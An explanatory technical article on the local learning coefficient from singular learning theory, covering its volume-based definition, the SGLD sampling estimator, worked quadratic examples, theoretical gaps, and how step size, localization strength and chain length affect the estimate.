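# Estimating the local learning coefficient by sampling a network's weights

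## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly data constrain the weights of a trained neural network. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can give the same function. The lower the LLC, the more the weights can change before the network gets worse at its task.

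A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A toy model has a handful and a large language model has billions. The loss measures how badly the network does on its data. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next, averaged over a lot of text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. We can picture each setting of the d weights as a point in a d-dimensional space, with the loss as the height of the ground above that point. Training moves downhill until it reaches a minimum, a point w* at the bottom of a basin from which no small step leads lower.

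The bottom of the basin is usually not a single point. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If you double all the weights going into such a unit and halve the weights coming out, the network still computes the same function. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives another example: if a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values, because nothing downstream uses the result. This freedom to move weights in some directions with little or no change in loss is called degeneracy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, called the rescaling kind of degeneracy boring, since every ReLU network has it everywhere. He was interested in how different ways of fitting the same data leave different weights free. The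 LLC measures how much freedom there is at a particular solution.

### Volume near a minimum

The definition, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give it, goes through volume. Take a small ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss than w* itself. Pick a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is within ε of its value at w*. (The loss here is the population loss, an average over the whole distribution that the data came from, rather than over a finite sample.) As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and for small ε it follows the law

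V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the LLC. It is always a positive rational number. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and when m = 1 the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is simply proportional to ε^λ. Multiplying the tolerance by a then multiplies the volume by a^λ.

Two losses, each with two weights, illustrate what the exponent λ measures. The loss w1² + w2² forms a round bowl. The region where it is below ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w1²·w2⁴ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the bottom of its basin is a pair of crossing lines. The region where this loss is below ε is the set where |w1|·w2² is less than √ε. Inside the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, that region has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/4.

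At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the cross-shaped region has an area of 0.76, out of 4 for the whole square. Halving the tolerance removes half of the disc's area and about 15 per cent of the cross's.

The logarithm appears when more than one variable determines λ. Levine works through a²·b², whose low-loss region has an area of order ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a product of even powers like this, λ is the smallest reciprocal of the powers, and m is the number of variables that attain it. In w1²·w2⁴, only w2 attains the smallest reciprocal, 1/4, while in a²·b² both variables attain 1/2. Real losses rarely look like a product of powers, but a 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees changes of variables that bring any analytic loss into this form near a minimum (the rule then needs a correction for how the change stretches space). This is also why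 λ is always rational. Finding such a change of variables by hand is feasible only for small models.

We can also read the exponent in bits of information. Specifying where in the ball the low-loss weights lie takes −log₂ of the fraction of the ball that they fill. Halving an already small tolerance shrinks that fraction by a factor of 2^λ (when m = 1), so specifying the location takes λ more bits. That is one more bit per halving for the round bowl and a quarter of a bit for the loss w1²·w2⁴.

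In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) formalized this reading as a theorem about codes. A sender first transmits a model of the data, specified only as precisely as necessary, and then sends n data points encoded using that model. They proved that a code of this kind exists whose excess length grows as λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n, compared with the best code for someone who already knows the true distribution. The code assigns short codewords to distributions that fill a lot of weight space, because coarse weights are enough to specify them. The sender and receiver have to agree on the network's architecture beforehand, which matters later for what "simple" means.

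### Effective parameters

If the data determine all d weights, the loss near w* is a sum of d squares with positive coefficients. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Statisticians call a model regular when different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information (the matrix that measures how steeply, to second order, a model's predictions change as its weights move) has no flat directions. Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, for which λ can be found by counting parameters.

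Degeneracy lowers λ. In Murfet's example on AXRP, there are ten weights but the loss is a sum of only eight squares, so two weights are free and λ falls from 10/2 to 8/2. This suggests reading 2λ as an effective number of parameters. Murfet, Wei and colleagues defend that reading in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), but point out that 2λ need not be a whole number. For the loss w1²·w2⁴, the volume gives 2λ = 1/2, or half an effective parameter.

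### Why curvature is not enough

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, can be used both to count flat directions, as in the example where eight squares out of ten give 8/2, and to measure curvature. Its rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature, and its determinant is the product of all the curvatures. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives the volume at a minimum with no degeneracy as roughly |det H|^(−1/2)·ε^(d/2). A single flat direction makes the determinant zero, and the formula then predicts an infinite volume inside a finite ball. The standard fix, which *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) rejects, is to add a small constant to the zero curvatures. The volume is then finite, but it depends on the choice of constant.

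Counting flat directions works better, and it is exact for pure sums of squares. It fails when the loss rises along a "flat" direction, but more slowly than a square. For example, a²·b² and w1²·w2⁴ both have an all-zero Hessian at the origin. The count gives zero effective parameters for each, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

The Hessian's rank still bounds λ. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that the rank is never more than 2λ at a local minimum. One of their test cases is a 10-by-2 matrix times a 2-by-3 matrix, 26 weights in all, fitted to a target of rank one. Their formulas give λ = 7 at two different perfect solutions. The Hessian has rank 14 at the first, which matches 2λ, and rank 12 at the second. The low-loss volume shrinks with the same exponent around both, even though the lower rank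 makes the second look simpler. Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, argued for an upper bound on λ, with each direction without curvature adding at most 1/4. Together, the two bounds put λ between 6 and 9.5 for the rank-12 solution. In a large network, where most of the curvatures can be zero, the range is too wide to be much use.

Another defect of curvature is that it depends on the units used for the weights. If we write the loss w² in terms of u = 10w, it becomes u²/100, and the curvature drops a hundredfold although the model hasn't changed. ReLU networks allow this kind of rescaling at every neuron, so one can make a minimum look sharper or flatter at will.

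Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC does not change under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse. Near w*, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, c1 and c2, so the new volume lies between c1·V(ε) and c2·V(ε) for every ε. Constant factors do not affect how the volume scales as ε goes to zero, so λ and m stay the same. The volume at any fixed ε does change, which is why the definition needs the limit.

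Because λ is defined in the limit of small tolerance, it can differ from the scaling seen at larger tolerances. For example, the loss w1² + 0.000001·w2² has λ = 1. But if both weights are confined to the range from −1 to 1, w2 barely affects the loss at any tolerance well above a millionth, and the volume there scales as if λ were 1/2. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob raises a related worry about the theory as a whole. Its formulas are exact as the amount of data goes to infinity, but he warns that in a model with very many weights, the errors at any finite amount could be enormous.

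### From Watanabe's coefficient to a local one

Watanabe was not trying to describe individual networks. His question was how a Bayesian learner behaves, one that starts with a prior distribution over all possible weights and reweights it as data arrive. The free energy of such a learner is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigns to the n data points. Lower is better. Watanabe proved that it grows as

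n·L + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n

plus a remainder that stays bounded in probability, where L is the average loss of the best weights on the data. Put d/2 in place of λ, with m = 1, and this is the Bayesian information criterion, the textbook formula that penalises a model for each parameter it has. For a neural network the textbook penalty is too harsh, since λ can be far below d/2. The same λ sets how well the learner predicts new data: its expected error falls as λ/n.

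This λ describes the whole weight space. Edmund Lau, Zach Furman, George Wang, Murfet and Susan Wei restricted the calculation to a ball around w*, the weights that training found (a conference version of their paper appeared in 2025). The free-energy formula still holds in the ball if w* is at least as degenerate as any equally good point near it. It also requires a technical condition on the variance of the loss, which may or may not hold for real data. They based their estimator on this local formula.

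### Does a low value mean a simple function?

Among solutions that fit equally well, the Bayesian learner ends up concentrating on those with the lowest λ. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that a learner's bias depends on its prior and on the map from weights to functions, and that the theory doesn't specify either. A machine could be built in which the complicated functions have the low λ. The preference for low λ therefore doesn't by itself show that the learner favours simple functions, or explain why large networks do well on unseen data.

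Skalse illustrated his objection with a machine that has 15 weights and fits fourth-degree polynomials. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He thought the high-degree solutions had the lower λ. This looks wrong, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whichever polynomial is the true one, so λ is always 5/2 and only the multiplicity varies. But the objection does not depend on this example. Murfet also had doubts about the example, but agreed in the comments under the post that machines of the kind Skalse had in mind exist.

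Lau and colleagues supply a cleaner one in their reply. Let f1 be a simple function, such as the identity, and f2 a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. Build a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f = w⁸·f1 + (1 − w⁸)·f2

At w = 1 the model computes f1, the identity. Near that point the squared error grows as (w − 1)², so λ = 1/2. At w = 0 the model computes f2, the lookup table. The error there grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If the tolerance is one ten-thousandth of the squared distance between the two functions, 56 per cent of settings of w count as the lookup table and about 0.1 per cent as the identity.

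Lau and colleagues answer Skalse by distinguishing two kinds of complexity. The first is a property of the task, and is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function (its Kolmogorov complexity). The second depends on the particular model, and is the amount of information needed to steer that model's weights to the function. The LLC measures the second kind. For example, if the weight is v = w⁸ instead of w, the model can still represent exactly the same functions, but λ becomes 1/2 at both ends. The invariance proof does not apply here because the eighth root is not smooth at zero. Lau and colleagues accept Skalse's objection that explaining a bias towards simplicity by a bias towards low λ is, on its own, a tautology.

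They find their example contrived. They suggest, without proof, that the weights of a real network act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions, in which case λ might track the complexity of the task after all. Skalse agreed in the comments that his polynomial machine was pathological, and wrote that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. He and Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks trained on natural data should have a low λ in the first place, and Murfet wrote that he did not know much about that question.

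## How does sampling weights produce an estimate?

The estimator that Lau and colleagues designed moves a trained network's weights around near w*, records the loss at each stop, and compares the average with the loss at w* itself:

λ̂ = nβ·(average sampled loss − loss at w*)

The hat on λ̂ marks it as an estimate. The multiplier nβ and the way of moving the weights both follow from the formula for the local free energy.

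### From free energy to a Gaussian pull

Write L_n(w) for the loss averaged over the n data points. Unlike the population loss, this is something we can compute. The local free energy is F = −log Z, where Z is the integral of exp(−n·L_n(w)) over the ball around w*. (A prior also enters the integral, but it does not change the leading terms.)

Z is almost a volume. Wherever the loss is within about 1/n of its minimum, exp(−n·L) stays close to its value at w*, and beyond that it drops quickly towards zero. So Z is roughly exp(−n·L(w*)) times V(1/n), the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. When m = 1, the volume law gives V(1/n) ≈ c·n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm, and leaving out a constant, we recover the leading terms of Watanabe's formula,

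F ≈ n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n

and therefore λ ≈ (F − n·L_n(w*))/log n. Lau and colleagues call this the idealized estimator, because nobody can compute F for a large network. Throwing random points into the ball and averaging does not work. If the data determine 1,000 weights, λ is 500, and each halving of the tolerance shrinks the target by a factor of 2^500. No random point would ever land in it.

A sampler that starts at w* is already in the low-loss region, so it doesn't have to find it. But it would have to check at every step whether it had crossed the hard edge of the ball. Lau and colleagues replaced that edge with a Gaussian centred on w*, multiplying the integrand by exp(−(γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²) and integrating over all weights. A larger localization strength γ keeps the sampled weights closer to w*. In a direction where the loss is completely flat, they spread around w* with a standard deviation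 of 1/√γ.

### Why an average at one temperature is enough

Samples give averages, while F is the logarithm of an integral. The link between them is a device from statistical physics. Put a factor β, the inverse temperature, in front of the loss, and define

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where φ is the Gaussian, scaled so that it integrates to one. Differentiating with respect to β brings down a factor of n·L_n(w) inside the integral. The slope of F(β) is therefore the average of n·L_n(w) over weights drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·L_n(w))·φ(w). This is the localized tempered posterior, the distribution that the sampler aims for. A small β flattens it, letting the weights wander to higher losses.

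The free energy we want is F(1). Since F(0) is zero, F(1) is the area under the slope of F between β = 0 and β = 1. We could estimate this area by running the sampler at many temperatures, but *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) uses a single temperature instead. Because the interval has length one, the area equals the slope at some point in the interval. The slope always falls as β rises, so there is only one such point, β*. At β*, the average of n·L_n(w) equals the free energy exactly.

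For large n, the slope is about n·L_n(w*) + λ/β, except when β is extremely small, and the free energy is about n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n. The two are equal when β = 1/log n, so β* should be close to 1/log n. Watanabe proved that β*·log n converges to 1 as n grows. He called n times the average loss at β = 1/log n the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. It has the same two leading terms as the free energy, even when the model is singular and the true distribution is unknown.

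Put the WBIC in place of F in the idealized estimator, and use 1/log n = β:

λ̂ = (average of n·L_n(w) − n·L_n(w*))/log n = nβ·(average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*))

With a million data points, log n is 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss rises from 2.00 to 2.01, λ̂ is 724. Multiplying by nβ also magnifies any error in the two losses.

Choosing β = 1/log n also reduces the noise from the finite dataset relative to the excess loss we are measuring. A finite dataset makes L_n differ from the population loss, and in Watanabe's proof this discrepancy is about √(K/n) at weights with excess loss K. At β = 1, the sampled weights have an excess loss of order 1/n, so the discrepancy is as large as the excess loss itself. At β = 1/log n, the excess loss is log n times larger, but the discrepancy is only √(log n) times larger.

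By the main theorem in Watanabe's paper, the estimate still differs from λ by a random amount U·√(λ/(2·log n)), plus smaller terms. U has mean zero, and its variance is below 1 if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. In that case, for λ = 100 and n = 10⁶, the standard deviation of the random term is at most 1.9. Running the sampler for longer does not reduce this error, because it comes from the particular dataset. More data reduces it very slowly. Halving it would require increasing n from 10⁶ to 10²⁴. In regular models, the random term vanishes.

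The argument also applies to losses that do not come from prediction. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free-energy formula and the WBIC to agents that learn from rewards. It replaced the loss with the regret, which is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best achievable.

### Drawing the samples

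The sampler has to produce weights from the localized tempered posterior of a network with perhaps millions of weights. Lau and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which changes the weights at each step by

Δw = (ε/2)·[−nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ·(w* − w)] + η

L_B is the loss on a small random batch B of the data, and ε is the step size.

The first term in the brackets, −nβ·∇L_B(w), moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. This is an ordinary training step with a learning rate of ε·nβ/2. The second term, γ·(w* − w), comes from the Gaussian and pulls each weight back towards its trained value with a force proportional to the distance. The last term, η, is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε, drawn separately for every weight. Without this noise, the weights would settle at a minimum.

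The method works because the factor ε/2 balances the variance ε. Hitchcock and Hoogland trace this balance to Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion that leaves a chosen probability distribution unchanged if its drift is half the gradient of the log-probability. SGLD replaces the motion with small steps and the exact gradient with a batch estimate. Both replacements introduce errors, which shrink with the step size.

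For deep linear networks of about a million weights, Lau and colleagues used n = 10⁶, γ = 1 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸. With these settings, the gradient term acts like training with a learning rate of 0.0018. At each step, the noise moves each weight by about 0.0002, and the pull toward w* reduces the weight's distance from w* by one forty-millionth. Over a run of 50,000 steps, a weight that has no effect on the loss drifts by about 0.05.

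The complete algorithm is short:

1. Set β = 1/log n, and start with w = w*.
2. Draw a batch of data and compute its loss at the current weights.
3. Record that loss, and use the same computation to get the gradient.
4. Change the weights by the SGLD formula.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for thousands of steps.
6. Discard the losses from the burn-in, the early part of the run in which the loss is still climbing, and average the rest.
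7. Compute the loss at w* on the whole dataset, subtract it from the average, and multiply by nβ.

Step 3 avoids most of the computation by using the batch loss in place of the loss over the entire dataset, which each sample would in principle require. Computing the gradient already takes a forward pass on the batch, and this pass also gives the batch loss, so a sample takes about as much computation as one training step. The batch loss equals the full loss on average, as long as the batch is drawn at random and independently of the current weights. We record it before updating the weights because it would be too low after they had moved to fit that batch.

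However, the batch losses are noisy, and multiplying by nβ amplifies the noise. Suppose the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, and we average 5,000 independent batches of 500. The error in the average is only 0.0006, but multiplying by nβ turns it into an error of about 46 in λ̂. An error that size is negligible if λ is in the thousands, but it makes the estimate useless if λ is ten. Lau and colleagues shuffled the data once and took consecutive batches from it, so much of the noise cancels over each full pass.

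Researchers have since followed this recipe less strictly. Urdshals and colleagues treat nβ and γ as hyperparameters, and their sampler adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients.

### Doing without the loss at w*

Multiplying by nβ magnifies small errors in the baseline, but a corollary of Watanabe's theorem lets us estimate λ without one. The average of n·L_n(w) is about n·L_n(w*) + λ/β, so if we sample at two temperatures and subtract the averages, the first term cancels. Dividing by the difference in 1/β then gives an estimate of λ. This requires a second run of the sampler.

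*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean. The first derivative of the free energy gives the mean and the second gives the variance, and (nβ)² times the variance of the sampled losses also tends to λ. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so this estimate needs no baseline.

Batch noise damages the variance more than the mean, because noise in the recorded losses averages out of a mean but always adds to a variance. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) measured this effect on the one-weight loss w², where λ = 1/2. With nβ = 10,000, Cai added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each evaluation and averaged 64 evaluations per step. The variance formula gave an estimate of 6.83 for λ. Cai then used the spread among evaluations at the same weights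 to estimate the noise's contribution to the variance. Subtracting that contribution lowered the estimate to 0.58.

Cai also tried the ordinary mean formula with the lowest recorded loss as the baseline, which gave an estimate of 11.0. The lowest of tens of thousands of noisy loss readings was about 0.001 below the true minimum, and multiplying that gap by 10,000 added about 10 to the estimate. Computing the loss at w* once, over the whole dataset, avoids this problem.

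### A worked example

For a quadratic loss we can find λ̂ with a pencil. Choose coordinates centred on w* in which the loss is L(w*) + ½·Σ μ_i·w_i², where the curvatures μ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The localized tempered posterior is then proportional to

exp(−½·Σ (nβ·μ_i + γ)·w_i²)

so each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(nβ·μ_i + γ). Direction i raises the average loss by half its curvature times this variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

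λ̂ = ½·Σ nβ·μ_i/(nβ·μ_i + γ)

Cai derives a more general formula that also covers points where the loss has a nonzero slope. It reduces to this one at a minimum.

A steep direction contributes almost exactly 1/2, however steep it is. Higher curvature makes the loss more sensitive to each movement, but it also confines the weights to smaller movements, and the two effects cancel. A flat direction contributes nothing. Between these extremes, the contribution rises with the curvature μ and equals 1/4 at μ = γ/(nβ), where the loss and the pull confine the weight equally.

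Bayesian statisticians have long used the same sum without the factor of one half. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) calls it the effective dimension, which counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. For a quadratic loss, λ̂ is therefore half the effective dimension.

Curvature alone misses a direction in which the loss rises as w⁴. Without the pull, w has probability proportional to exp(−nβ·w⁴). Measuring w in units of (nβ)^(−1/4) removes nβ from the exponent, so the integral of this expression over w is a constant times (nβ)^(−1/4), and the free energy is ¼·log(nβ) plus a constant. The slope of the free energy with respect to nβ is 1/(4nβ), which is the average excess loss. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/4. With γ = 1, the pull barely changes this result, because the loss already keeps w within a few hundredths of zero.

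For n = 10⁶ and γ = 1, the contributions are:

| Loss along the direction | Spread of the sampled weight | Contribution to λ̂ | Contribution to the true λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½·w² (μ = 1) | 0.004 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| ½·0.00001·w² (μ = 10⁻⁵) | 0.76 | 0.21 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ (μ = 0) | 0.035 | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| constant (μ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A network with a hundred directions of each kind would have λ = 125, but exact sampling would give λ̂ = 96. The whole shortfall comes from the shallow quadratic directions, which are more than half free at the estimator's finite tolerance.

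The formula also assumes the sampler has run long enough to explore every direction. With the step size that Lau and colleagues used for million-weight networks, the sampler needs over 20 million steps to reach its full spread along a direction with μ = 10⁻⁵. After 50,000 steps, that direction would contribute about 0.001 instead of 0.21. In a real run, the steeper directions contribute most of the estimate, and how many contribute depends on the run's length and step size.

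Convergence is even slower when directions interact. For example, the loss a²·b² has a true λ of 1/2 with multiplicity 2. Cai's exact formula for this loss, with a Gaussian pull centred on the crossing point, gives an estimate of 0.43 at nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1. The gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of nβ, so reducing it to 0.01 would take an nβ of about 3 × 10⁴².

### What the proofs cover

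Watanabe's proof of the WBIC result assumes that the set of weights is bounded, that the loss on each data point is an analytic function of the weights, and that the loss satisfies a condition on its variance. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that when the result is applied to a small ball around w*, the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average error goes to zero as n grows. They add that the Gaussian pull does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because a Gaussian never reaches zero and so does not confine the weights to a bounded set.

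Lau and colleagues state that, by an extension of Watanabe's proof, the WBIC and the free energy with the Gaussian pull share their leading terms, with some number λ̃ as the coefficient in both. They conjecture that λ̃ equals the LLC at w* under suitable conditions on γ. They leave those conditions to future work and rely on experiments in the meantime.

Some condition is necessary. If training on the earlier loss, w1²·w2⁴, stopped at w1 = 0, w2 = 1, the loss near that point would behave like w1², so the LLC there would be 1/2, and a ball of radius 1/2 would give that answer. The more degenerate line w2 = 0 is one unit away. With γ = 1, that distance is only one standard deviation of the pull, and the low-loss volume around the line is large enough to dominate the average. At nβ = 72,400, λ̂ is then about 0.25, which is the LLC on the line. With γ = 100, the line is ten standard deviations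 away and λ̂ is 0.50.

A lower minimum elsewhere causes the same problem. With γ = 1, the penalty subtracts 50 from the exponent at a point 10 away from w*, but a loss just 0.001 lower than at w* adds 72. The exact distribution would therefore have a density e²² times higher there than at w*, a factor of billions. The amount added grows with n while the penalty stays fixed, so no fixed γ prevents this in the limit of infinite data. In practice the sampler starts at w* and may never get that far in a run of ordinary length. This helps the estimate, but it means that the estimate depends partly on the sampler's failure to reach the distribution in the formula.

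There is a separate gap in the theory of whether SGLD converges. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that existing theorems generally require a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, commonly that it grow no faster than linearly. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates these conditions when N ≥ 2. The full-gradient version of the algorithm has been proven to diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. These results concern the whole weight space, but estimating the LLC only requires SGLD to behave well near w*. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining why local sampling works in experiments as an open theoretical problem.

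The theory also takes w* to be a minimum of the population loss, but training finds weights that fit the particular dataset. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this uses the data twice, once to choose w* and once to measure the loss around it. The loss at the fitted weights is a little too low, which pushes λ̂ up. Watanabe had warned against substituting fitted weights for the population minimum in singular models, where the difference in loss can be much larger than in regular ones. This difference shrinks relative to log n as the dataset grows, and Lau and colleagues saw no harm from the substitution in their experiments on deep linear networks.

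### How it differs from a flatness measure

Researchers were measuring how random changes to the weights affect the loss long before the LLC. One family of measures comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a network's error on new data using its loss under such changes. The standard version adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size σ to every weight and records the average rise in loss. For small σ, the rise is about ½σ²·tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator has the same form, apart from the factor nβ. However, the distribution of their noise depends on the loss.

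With fixed noise of σ = 0.01, a direction with curvature 1 raises the loss by 0.00005, and a direction with curvature 100 raises it by a hundred times as much, but each contributes 0.50 to λ̂. A few very steep directions can therefore dominate the flatness measure, while λ̂ comes closer to counting directions. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ adds 0.00000003 to the flatness measure, less than a thousandth of what the curvature-1 direction adds, but it adds half as much as that direction to λ̂.

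Rescaling a weight changes its fixed-noise result by the same factor as its curvature. The rescaling hardly affects λ̂, provided the loss in that direction is still steep compared with the pull toward the trained weights.

The shape of the noise matters too. Around the crossing of a²·b², the low-loss region is a cross with long thin arms. Samples from the localized tempered posterior spread along the arms. A round Gaussian cloud mostly falls outside this region unless it is very small, in which case it covers only the centre.

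If the pull γ is much larger than nβ·μ in every direction, the quadratic formula becomes nβ·tr(H)/(2γ), which is nβ times the fixed-noise measure with σ² = 1/γ. Setting γ too high therefore makes the estimate a measure of curvature.

Fixed noise is much easier to apply than SGLD. Each draw is independent of the last, so there is no burn-in, and computing the loss takes only a forward pass. SGLD needs the gradient at every step because the distribution it samples from depends on the shape of the loss.

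## Which sampler settings matter, and how does the estimate fail?

A user of the SGLD estimator has to choose the step size ε, the number of steps, how many of them to discard, the localization strength γ, the inverse temperature nβ and the batch size. None of these settings appears in the definition of the LLC, but the estimate λ̂ depends on all of them. In Lau and colleagues' experience, mostly with deep linear networks (networks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity, for which the true learning coefficient is known), the step size matters most.

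### Step size

For a quadratic loss we can work out the effect of the step size exactly. Let s be the learning rate of SGLD's gradient term, ε·nβ/2, times the curvature μ in some direction. If the pull towards w* is weak, a long run gives that direction a contribution of

½/(1 − s/2)

when the correct value is 1/2. Cai derived an equivalent formula for the loss w² and checked it. At s = 0.1 the formula gives 0.526, and the sampler returned 0.528. At s = 0.2 the two values were 0.556 and 0.555. At s = 1 the contribution is double what it should be. At s = 2 each step carries the weight past the minimum to the same distance on the other side, so the noise accumulates and the chain diverges. With the settings that Lau and colleagues used for million-weight networks, this would happen in any direction with a curvature above about 1,100. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for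 the whole network.

Divergence is easy to notice because the loss climbs until it overflows. A step size that is somewhat too large is harder to notice because it only makes λ̂ too high.

A step size that is too small usually makes λ̂ too low, because the weights are still close to w* when the run ends. But an unfinished run biases the estimate towards the starting loss, so λ̂ can be too high if the run starts above the minimum. Cai ran chains on a²·b² from a = b = 0.2, where the loss is slightly above its minimum. With the smallest step size, the estimate after 100,000 steps was 3.3, while exact sampling would have given 0.43.

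A user can check for both errors by repeating the estimate at many step sizes. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) did this for small transformers trained on regression problems. The researchers plotted λ̂ against the step size ε for several values of nβ and looked for a plateau, a range of ε over which λ̂ hardly changed. From the settings on a plateau, they chose the largest nβ, and then the largest ε, to keep the chains short.

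### The acceptance check

Lau and colleagues recommend a check borrowed from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes a Langevin step from w to w′ and then accepts it with probability

min(1, π(w′)·q(w | w′) / (π(w)·q(w′ | w)))

where π is the density we want to sample from and q(w′ | w) is the probability density of a step from w landing at w′. In continuous Langevin motion, moves from w to w′ are exactly as common as moves back, and the ratio is 1. Finite steps upset this balance. MALA repairs the damage by rejecting some of the steps, but doing so with minibatches is usually ineffective or slow. Lau and colleagues therefore only compute the probability, on perhaps one step in twenty, and accept every step regardless. They recommend a step size that keeps the average between 0.90 and 0.95.

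Their appendix mistakenly says to increase the step size when acceptance is below this range and decrease it when acceptance is above. As the same appendix explains, low acceptance indicates large numerical error, so it calls for a smaller step. When acceptance is above 0.95, a larger step would save computation. The appendix's formula for q also assumes noise of variance 2ε, while the noise in their SGLD update has variance ε. Replacing ε with ε/2 in the formula corrects this mismatch.

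The acceptance check becomes stricter as networks grow, because errors from all directions add up in the acceptance ratio. If a million directions have the same curvature, an acceptance of 0.90 to 0.95 requires s to be about 0.003 to 0.005, which inflates λ̂ by only about 0.2 per cent. With one direction, the same acceptance allows a step roughly a hundred times larger. Lau and colleagues needed smaller steps for larger networks, going from ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps for about a thousand weights to ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps for about a hundred million.

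High acceptance does not mean that the chain has run for long enough. Very small steps almost always pass.

### Chain length and burn-in

Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow rise can mean the estimate is much too low. In their experiments, they discarded the first 90 per cent of every run.

Judging flatness by eye is subjective, so *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* adds numerical checks. It uses eight chains of 4,000 steps and discards the first 2,500 steps of each. The Geweke diagnostic compares the average over the first tenth of the remaining steps with the average over the last half, and a value between −2 and 2 suggests that the chain has settled. Most of the chains fell well outside this range. The paper treats the trends as too small to matter and uses the percentage difference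 between the two averages instead. This difference was below 1 per cent at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2 per cent at 22.

Measuring drift as a percentage of the raw loss can mislead, because λ̂ depends only on the excess over the loss at w*. If the loss at w* is 2.000 and the sampled loss drifts from 2.009 to 2.011, the drift is 0.1 per cent of the raw loss but about 20 per cent of λ̂.

The same researchers also used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Values below 1.1 or 1.2 are usually considered good. But here all the chains start at w*, so the statistic can be low while the loss is still rising in every chain.

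### Localization strength and inverse temperature

In the quadratic formula, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½·nβ·μ/(nβ·μ + γ), which depends on γ and nβ only through the ratio γ/(nβ). Directions with curvature far below this ratio contribute very little, so raising γ and lowering nβ both remove shallow directions from the estimate.

Published settings vary widely. The table compares the million-weight deep linear networks and the regression transformers with two other cases. These are a two-layer network that Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained on modular addition in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), and a small transformer from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024).

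| Network | ε | nβ | γ | Steps per chain | γ/(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 72,400 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.000014 |
| Regression transformer | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 0.01 | 4,000 | 0.00033 |
| Modular-addition network | 10⁻⁴ | 30 | 5 | 700 | 0.17 |
| Small transformer | 10⁻³ | 30 | 200 | 200 | 6.7 |

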